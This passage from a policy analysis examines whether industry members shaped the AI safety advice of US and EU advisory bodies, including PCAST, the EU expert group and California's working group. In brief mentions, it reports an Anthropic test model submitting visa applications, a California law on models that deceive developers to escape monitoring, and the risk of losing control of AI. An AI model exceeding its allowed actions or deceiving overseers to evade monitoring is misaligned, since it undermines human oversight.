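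The study does not establish that companies steered the committees towards benefits and away from the most serious risks, mainly because Migineishvili and colleagues did not test whether committees with more industry members or witnesses wrote less about risk. Many of the committees' members were legislators or state officials. Georgia's report, for example, came from a Senate study committee. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 contributors came from industry, but this does not mean that companies controlled the text, and New Jersey's committee may not have been typical.

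The comparison with research also exaggerates the gap. The catalogue draws on documents selected because they classify AI risks, while a state committee may have had to write about jobs, schools and the use of chatbots in public offices. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this difference. An academic report on AI in agriculture would probably leave out most of the catalogue too.

The committees' tasks could explain much of the emphasis on benefits. Eleven of the 18 set out to promote economic growth, ten set out to improve government services, and some did both. Wisconsin's governor asked for advice on AI and the workforce. Weapons and national defence are mainly federal matters, so a state committee might have left them out even if it took them seriously. Timing could also matter, since Vermont's committee reported in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made advanced AI a common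 subject of public debate.

Industry influence alone doesn't explain some of the results. Carvão and colleagues found that companies rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination in their comments on the Action Plan, yet half of the state committees raised AI's unequal performance across groups, about three times the share of research documents. Anthropic had asked for compulsory tests for national security dangers, which most of the committees ignored. If Field's survey is a guide, many of the academics who advised the states would not have known the main arguments about AI pursuing its own goals.

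Still, none of the 18 reports mentioned that risk, which left a gap in the advice states received, whatever the reason. A legislator who read every report would not have learned that many researchers take the risk seriously.

### Testing for an effect of membership

Researchers could start by adding the information missing from the state study, namely each committee's members, chair, drafters and witnesses, along with their employers and financial ties. The people scoring the reports should not know who sat on which committee, and they should also score how strict and how binding the recommendations are.

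That would show whether committees with a larger share of industry members give different advice, but not whether those members cause the difference, because governors and legislators who favour light regulation may also appoint more business people. Researchers would therefore have to compare committees with similar tasks, dates and appointing officials, and eighteen reports are too few for this. Even in a simple comparison of nine industry-heavy committees with nine others, the share mentioning a given risk would have to differ by roughly 60 percentage points for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

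Comparing a committee's advice before and after its membership changes would help with the selection problem, especially when a company employee leaves only because a fixed term has ended. Successive drafts would also be useful because they could show whether a topic was removed and who asked for the change.

An experiment would give the clearest answer. Researchers could recruit qualified people from companies, universities and civil society, and assign them at random to panels with different numbers of company staff. Every panel would get the same question and evidence. Random assignment would rule out government preferences as the explanation for any difference in the advice. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of panels that recommend compulsory testing, researchers would need almost 60 panels of each kind. Panels that met for a day or two would make this affordable,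 but their members would have less at stake than real government advisers.

Researchers could learn a lot with little extra work by asking members for their private views before and after the meeting. If company staff began with different views and everyone else kept theirs, their effect on the advice would come from their votes. If the others moved towards the company staff's views, it would come from persuasion, which the studies of drug committees could barely measure. Researchers could also promise some members anonymity and publish the names of others, to test whether academics with company funding become less critical when companies can see what they said.

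This experiment would show only that the advice differed. To find out which panels gave better advice, researchers would have to include some questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a safety test will catch a fault engineers deliberately put into a model.

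## US federal AI advisory bodies and what they recommended

Four federal bodies of outside advisers have dealt with AI safety since 2018. The table compares them, grouping members by their main job when they were appointed and counting investors and trade associations as industry.

| | National Security Commission on AI | National AI Advisory Committee | AI Safety and Security Board | PCAST (current members) |
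|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2018–2021 | From 2022 | April 2024 to January 2025 | From March 2026 |
| Who appointed it | Mostly members of Congress | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | President |
| Industry seats | 6 of 15 | 13 of 27 | 13 of 22 | 12 of 13 |
| Other seats | 3 former officials, 3 nonprofit research or investment bodies, 2 universities, 1 federal laboratory | 7 universities, 7 nonprofits and unions | 5 civil society, 3 public officials, 1 university | 1 university |
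| Chair | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Miriam Vogel, head of a nonprofit | The Homeland Security Secretary | A venture capitalist and a White House official |
| Charge | AI and national security | AI policy in general | AI in critical infrastructure | Science and technology; since October 2026, also AI risk |
| Main safety advice | Human control of nuclear weapons, more testing of military AI | Wider use of a voluntary risk framework, reporting of AI incidents | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside review of riskier models | None published |
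| Main omission | Safety duties for civilian developers | Dangerous abilities, in its first report | Binding rules | Not yet known |
| Public dissent | None | Some members wanted more emphasis on rights | None | Not yet known |
| Government response | Congress adopted many of its proposals | Agencies appointed chief AI officers | A new administration ended the board | Not yet known |

Only the last two bodies had an industry majority. The second body came close, with companies holding 13 of its 27 seats. Vogel could also be counted as industry, because her nonprofit, EqualAI, works with companies to reduce bias in AI, and that would give companies a majority of 14.

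### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in August 2018 and kept most of the appointments for itself. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one member each, the defence secretary chose two, and the commerce secretary chose one. The commission's membership therefore depended less on one president's preferences than the membership of the other three bodies did.

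The members elected Schmidt as chair. He had led Google until 2011 and still owned a large stake in its parent company, Alphabet. Four other members worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and another was a venture capitalist.

In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence treated AI largely as a contest with China. It asked the government to double its spending on civilian AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. On safety, it advised that only humans should authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that the armed forces should test AI systems more thoroughly. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would obey one. It briefly discussed keeping more general AI systems aligned with human goals, but did not propose safety duties for companies developing AI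 for civilian use.

In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. His ethics filings were confidential, so the public could not compare his investments with the commission's advice as it came out. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules.

The conflict of interest bears more directly on the commission's spending proposals than on its safety advice. An investor in AI companies gains when the government buys more AI. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies with staff on the commission, for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. They were the obvious candidates and might have won the contracts even if the commission had never existed. If industry members did bias the commission's advice, the bias would probably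 appear as proposals for extra spending, which a researcher looking only for weak safety rules would miss.

Congress wrote many of the commission's proposals into its annual defence laws. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the commission had urged. Many arms control experts had wanted the same thing, so the commission may not deserve the credit.

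The commission had also been working for more than a year before a judge ordered it to announce its meetings in 2020.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee and asked for members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, appointed the first 27 in April 2022. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic, as well as law professors and an official from the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

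The National AI Advisory Committee published its first report in May 2023. The committee recommended that the government promote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also recommended a senior official in charge of AI at every department and more money for enforcing civil rights law where AI is involved. The report contained little about the possibility that advanced models might escape human control or help people make weapons.

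Several members, including some from civil society groups, argued publicly that the advice should start from people's rights, as the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had done. Under risk management, an organisation weighs harms against benefits, whereas a right can forbid a practice even when its benefits are large. This disagreement is the clearest public dissent from any of the four bodies, and it concerned the form of the advice as much as its strictness.

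In November 2023, the committee recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, similar to those that collect reports of side effects from medicines. In an executive order signed the month before, President Biden told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. That matched the committee's earlier advice, although the White House had its own AI staff and could have reached the same conclusion without the committee.

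### The AI Safety and Security Board

Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's homeland security secretary, announced 22 members of the AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Thirteen were chief executives of companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The board's subject was critical infrastructure, so the heads of Delta Air Lines, the oil company Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman also had seats. Airlines and oil companies mostly use AI that others have developed.

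The civil-society members were Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only academic. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta was not a member.

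In November 2024, the department published a framework it had developed with the board. The framework divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and public bodies. Cloud companies should check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a higher risk to infrastructure. Infrastructure owners should monitor how AI systems perform and tell the public how they use them.

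The framework was voluntary, but this does not show that the chief executives blocked anything stricter, because binding rules would have needed other legal authority and Mayorkas had asked for practical guidance. Mayorkas both chaired the board and received its advice, and his department published the text. An outsider cannot tell which duties came from the companies, which from the civil rights groups and which from government staff.

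The board did not last long enough for anyone to judge its effect. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to its creation. The department dismissed the members of its advisory committees at about the same time, two months after the framework appeared.

### PCAST's new members

Eight of the thirteen people President Trump appointed to PCAST in March 2026 run, partly own or invest in companies that develop AI or supply computing for it. They are Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Dell, Jensen Huang, and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD. Four others come from other industries, namely nuclear energy, farm technology, and a mix of cryptocurrency and neurotechnology. The thirteenth is the physicist John Martinis, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2025.

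Earlier administrations chose fewer members from industry, and chose them from different roles. According to Taylor, two of the seven industry members in President Trump's first term were chief executives, and the other five were heads of research or chief technology officers. A head of research is more likely than a chief executive to know what happened when engineers tested a model, and usually has a smaller financial stake. Replacing heads of research with chief executives could therefore increase conflicts of interest and reduce technical knowledge, even if industry's share of the seats stayed the same.

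Published counts of earlier members differ slightly. The main alternative to Taylor's comes from *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, which *Scientific American* reprinted from *Nature*.

| PCAST | Source of the count | Members | University scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | Taylor | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Trump, first term | Scientific American | 13 | 7 | 54% |
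| Biden | Scientific American | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump, March 2026 | Both | 13 | 1 | 8% |

Taylor counted everyone who served during the first term. *Nature* left out the chair, which accounts for one of the two people missing from its total. The other may have served for only part of the term. Academics make up just over half of the members on either count.

The claim of "just one scientist" also depends on how "scientist" is defined. Su, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard all have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Su in electrical engineering, DeWitte in nuclear engineering and Mumgaard in applied plasma physics.

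If the President filled the remaining 11 seats with people from outside industry, the share of members from AI companies would fall to a third of the council (eight of 24), and the share from business as a whole would fall to half (twelve of 24). But the White House does not appear to have announced any additions by early December. Its page *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), dated October 26, still describes only the appointment of the "first members".

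### The choice of executives

The administration has described the council's purpose mainly in terms of competition. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser and a co-chair of the council, said it would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers and on keeping the United States ahead. The other co-chair, the venture capitalist David Sacks, said its recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. People who have built large technology companies are a natural choice for that task because they know what slows down a data centre or a new chip, and which government policies would help.

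Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy at Rice University, told *Nature* that PCAST's membership had historically reflected each president's priorities, and that this group was about what he would have expected. The administration ranks AI first and quantum technology second among its research priorities. It also wants to quadruple commercial nuclear power by 2050, which may explain why the group includes two nuclear executives. This is a clear example of the selection problem, so advice in favour of rapid development would be weak evidence that the members' jobs had influenced them.

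The administration's broader policy is consistent with this. When the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Critics objected to the council's gaps in expertise as well as its corporate ties. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologist and would leave the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. His objection became more serious in October, when the task force asked PCAST about biosecurity. Other scientists' views were more mixed. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on President Biden's council, called Martinis and Su outstanding.

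The council also draws from a narrow range of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have nobody on it, although the chief executives of all three sat on the Homeland Security board. It includes people from Meta and Andreessen's venture capital firm, which argued for fewer restrictions in 2025, but nobody from Anthropic, which asked for compulsory tests.

### The task force and its risk report

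President Trump created the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen's firm. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

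At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned the report from PCAST. Adopting the charter started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, and that window ends on February 12, 2027. The report's biosecurity section will also cover "dual-use applications", meaning uses of AI that can do both good and harm. For example, a model that helps design a vaccine might also help design a more dangerous virus.

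The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If the task force keeps to that approach, PCAST may also focus on voluntary measures. Readers could then wrongly attribute that focus to the members when it came from the charge.

The White House chose the advisers almost seven months before it asked them about risk. It could have added a biologist, a specialist in AI control or a critic of the industry when the question changed, but there is no sign that it did. The members are better suited to a report on how to build AI faster than to one on how AI could go wrong. The coming report's section on model control may be the most revealing, because Nvidia's chief executive is helping to write the report and Nvidia's own safety policy left out loss of control when researchers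 reviewed it in 2025.

PCAST's members may have less influence on its reports than a reader would assume from the membership list. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. A draft by neutral analysts could include dangers that the executives on the council would not have raised. The executives could still have the draft changed, and nobody outside would know unless the council released the earlier versions.

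As of December 5, 2026, PCAST does not appear to have published any part of the report. In a statement ABC News quoted in November, the White House said only that the President had commissioned it. News reports of the request do not mention a separate deadline, so the council may report before or after the window closes.

The task force has begun acting before receiving the advice. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, it warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems, similar to the reporting system that the National AI Advisory Committee recommended three years earlier. In November, the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets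 AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

On December 3, officials met six of the companies behind the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are also to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, twelve days before the task force's window closes. Unless PCAST reports early, its advice on model control will arrive after the companies have set their own first standards.

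Clayton may go further and let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. His criticism concerns the accord, not PCAST, but it shows how much influence the companies have without advisory seats. OpenAI and Anthropic are outside PCAST, yet they negotiated directly with the officials who will read its report.

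### The government's own testers

Officials can use advice from company executives more safely if they have their own experts to check it. For instance, if an executive says that a test for dangerous abilities is unreliable, government scientists can run the test. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is the obvious source of that expertise, but two reports in the autumn of 2026 raised doubts about its independence.

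In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

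Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously in November that the centre reports informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The money would help the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as well. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked for it to get more funding and support. This suggests that companies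 don't always want weak oversight, although OpenAI might also prefer one federal tester to many state regulators.

The White House completed a framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Riddle's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that the government has also dismissed hundreds of volunteer science advisers since President Trump returned to office.

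Kratsios's double role is a particular problem for the PCAST report because he co-chairs the council and, under the reported plan, would also supervise the government's senior testers. If the council made a doubtful claim about how well companies can control their models, the people best placed to correct it would answer to one of its chairs. They might still correct it, and closer contact could give the council test results it would not otherwise see. But outsiders could not easily check unless the findings were published.

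### Whether membership tracks advice

Among the three bodies that have reported, those with a larger share of industry members generally asked more of AI developers, which is not what one might expect if company members weakened safety advice. The national security commission had the smallest share of industry seats, at 40%, and asked almost nothing of civilian developers. The Homeland Security board had the largest, at 59%, and wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities and accept outside assessments.

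That does not mean chief executives make advice stricter. The commission finished before ChatGPT existed, and Congress had asked it about national security. The board started after companies had promised the White House that they would test their models, so its framework partly repeated those promises. The bodies also reported to different officials. Three bodies can be ranked by strictness in only six ways, so even a perfect match with industry share would be weak evidence, because it would occur by chance one time in six.

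The three bodies were more alike in how binding their advice was. None appears to have proposed a law requiring private developers to test models before release. Industry influence could explain this, but so could the preferences of the officials who appointed the members. The National AI Advisory Committee's 14 members from universities, nonprofits and unions could have outvoted the company members if they had all agreed, but the committee's main advice was still to promote a voluntary framework.

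By contrast, academics held about two thirds of the seats on President Biden's PCAST, including two of the three co-chair positions, held by Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology and Maria Zuber of MIT. In April 2024, the council met to consider a report called *Supercharging Research*, according to its minutes (PCAST, 2025). The report was mainly about using AI to speed up science. This mostly academic council stressed the benefits of AI, probably because it had set out to study AI's uses in research. The state AI committees, many of which had a mandate to promote growth, also wrote more about benefits than risks.

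Membership may have more clearly affected which topics the bodies covered and whether anyone dissented. The Homeland Security framework gives civil society its own responsibilities, which a board of only chief executives might not have thought of. The only public dispute was on the committee with the most members from outside industry and government. Both observations fit the theory that outsiders widen an agenda, but each comes from a single case.

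People who serve on more than one body could provide better evidence. Huang and Su were on the Homeland Security board and are now on PCAST, and Catz was on the national security commission. The Homeland Security board's 2024 framework called for tests of dangerous abilities and independent assessments. If PCAST's report leaves these out, Huang's and Su's employment cannot be the whole explanation, because they had the same jobs while serving on both bodies. The more likely causes would be the new president, the wording of the request, or the loss of the civil-society members and public officials who served with them in 2024.

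## AI advisory bodies led by academics or mixed groups

Four other bodies have considered similar questions with fewer company members than the US federal panels, or with company staff in a different role. Companies and their associations held half the seats on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Independent chairs wrote the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and company staff could only comment. Academics led California's working group on frontier AI, and an academic chairs the International AI Safety Report. If industry members weaken safety advice, these four bodies should have asked more of developers than the federal panels did.

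### The European Commission's expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, mainly to write ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI and then policy recommendations for the EU and its member states.

Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 company employees among the group's 52 members, or 26 people from industry once trade associations were included. That is exactly half, just short of being industry-heavy. Only four members were experts in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. After some members left and others replaced them, the final group had 23 members from industry, 17 academics, six from civil society and four from public bodies, according to Breton (2022), then the commissioner for the internal market, in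 *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. He said the Commission had needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. But it had originally planned for fewer companies and more civil society experts, according to internal documents described in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

The main dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group asked two members to draft them: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

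Metzinger says Ala-Pietilä then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, but she told *Wired*, in an article the Michael Dukakis Institute reprinted as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, that the group's work was balanced. The same article quotes a public comment in which Microsoft, a member of DigitalEurope, praised the group for writing about "concerns" instead of "red lines". This comment documents the companies' preference, but the evidence that industry representatives threatened to leave comes from Metzinger, who lost the argument.

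Smuha (2019), the Commission official who coordinated the group, gives a different impression in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She stresses that the group adopted its guidelines by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Every member signed, and nobody used the right to write a dissent. But consensus gives a great deal of power to any member willing to walk out. Although the rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, a group that wants everyone's signature may drop a passage most members support.

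Academics used the same threat against a different passage, a short section on longer-term concerns in the draft that the group, known as AI HLEG, published in December 2018. One concern was that an AI system able to design more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The draft called such scenarios speculative and possibly very unlikely, but recommended research on them because the harm could be very high. It also said that the members had not agreed on the section.

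According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. In the final guidelines, published in April 2019, the section was reduced to a footnote saying that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) describes working with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines that were also left out.

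Smuha reports that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they often did not split by stakeholder group. This fits Field's survey, in which academics were no more worried about catastrophic risk than people in industry. Replacing the company members with more professors might have preserved the red lines, but loss of control might still have appeared only in a footnote.

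EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and fellow member Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Floridi and Renda denied that the money affected their work. There is little reason to attribute Floridi's objection to his funding, since many researchers without such funding dismissed the same risks in 2019. The Commission says it checked the declarations of interest from members appointed in a personal capacity, but it refused to release them.

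Company members did not always get their way. When Google's representative suggested copying part of Google's own ethics principles into the guidelines, other members refused.

Metzinger (2019) told the European Parliament that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. That is a little too harsh, since the final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and rules out any system for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But it leaves developers to decide which systems those are. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

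The group may have needed vague language to reach agreement. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, argue that it left its central term, "trustworthy AI", open so that ethicists, lawyers and companies could all support it, and that industry's demands then prevailed in the text. They based this conclusion on a close reading of the guidelines and did not compare them with guidelines written by a group with fewer company members, which might have been just as vague.

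### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same group published its policy recommendations. It now advised governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals, define red lines and restrict autonomous weapons, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, which members of the group founded. The group also asked the EU to consider binding rules for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including duties to keep records, allow audits and undergo checks before use.

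The membership had hardly changed, so the new task probably explains most of the difference. Companies that had resisted red lines in a voluntary guide accepted a call for governments to define them. Different people also led the drafting. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the guidelines, were jointly responsible for the second report.

Critics still found the second report weak. Pachl called its section on regulation "rather watered-down". Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager was a member, complained that the report's overriding aim was to spread the use of AI as fast as possible, though it welcomed the proposed ban on mass scoring. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Veale, a law lecturer outside the group, criticised its framing, representation and expertise.

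The Commission followed only part of the group's advice. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports that when the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts. EUobserver found that only five of the guidelines' seven requirements for AI systems made it into the Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The Commission considered environmental and social well-being too vague to put into law.

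The red lines did better. The table traces the concerns in the 2018 draft to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identification without consent | Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions |
| AI posing as a human | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
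| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| Self-improving AI | Developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks, and the Act's preamble mentions problems of human control |

It is hard to say how much of this came from the group. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in 2019, before she took office as Commission president, and the European Parliament and national governments spent three years negotiating the text. ChatGPT appeared during those negotiations and made general-purpose models a much bigger concern. But the law still included bans, even though companies had succeeded in removing "red lines" from the guidelines.

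### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets general duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). One tier of the code covers all general-purpose models. A second tier, on safety and security, covers only models with "systemic risk" (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*).

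The Commission chose thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, to draft the code in four working groups. According to Euronews (2025), about 1,000 participants could send comments. Company staff were therefore roughly like the employees in the earlier voting example who explain what they know but cannot vote.

The chairs published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Each draft listed risks that companies would have to assess, and the chairs treated two of these risks very differently.

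| Version | Loss of human control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | On the main list | On the main list |
| December 2024 | On the main list | On the main list, if illegal |
| March 2025 | On the main list | Optional |
| July 2025 | On the main list | Off the main list, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |

Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask governments to reclassify large-scale, illegal discrimination as an optional risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl. The third draft made that change and also softened the copyright rules, for example by replacing "due diligence" on data bought from others with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it.

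As with the broadband committee's model code, the text changed while the people writing it stayed the same, which suggests that companies can alter advice without a seat. But the chairs may also have been persuaded on the merits. The Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. Civil society participants read the law differently, arguing in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that it requires developers to assess every systemic risk, even if others must assess it too.

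Both sides complained about the process. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, as only a few dozen of the nearly 400 organisations the Commission had approved were developers. But the developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Everyone else had to submit questions through an app and vote on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Participants also had little time to comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a March 30 deadline for feedback, less than three weeks after it came out.

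Companies gained another advantage near the end, when a few leading US developers got exclusive access to the latest text, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). Nemitz is a former Commission director, Oueslati works for an AI policy nonprofit, and both wanted a strict code.

The companies' greatest source of influence was probably their freedom not to sign. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Independent authors who need the companies' consent have to bargain with them, much as the members of the expert group had to bargain with anyone who threatened to leave. The authors still had some bargaining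 power, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act applied pressure from the other side, objecting to the third draft. One of them, Brando Benifei, told Fortune (2025) that he saw "space for improvement" after meeting the Commission's experts. The final code partly restored the duty to consider fundamental rights.

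The code still set strict requirements for the most dangerous capabilities. Companies with the riskiest models must assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must normally have outside evaluators test these models, report serious incidents within two to fifteen days depending on the harm, and not punish workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

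### California's working group

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo yearly audits. He then asked three people to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

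Newsom's choice is another example of the selection problem, because Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. She was also running an AI company she had co-founded, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the venture capital firms that lobbied against the bill. World Labs was probably too small for rules on the largest models to affect it directly, but its investors had a broader stake. Chayes had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft. A count by main employer would probably record none of the three as industry members.

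*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders assess their models. It proposed legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith and for employees who report dangers. It also favoured an incident-reporting system that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

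The working group warned that evidence on loss of control and evidence that models could help novices make weapons had both grown in the three months since its draft. But it did not endorse any bill or set an exact threshold for which models the rules should cover, so a legislator could have cited the report in support of either a strict law or a fairly mild one.

Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which turned several of the recommendations into law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and explain how they follow them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes injury or death, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The law also protects employees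 who work on such risks and report them. The working group had raised the possibility of protecting contractors too.

The legislature adopted the working group's advice on disclosure and incident reports but largely passed over outside testing, which may have been the group's most intrusive recommendation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Developers only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

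### The International AI Safety Report

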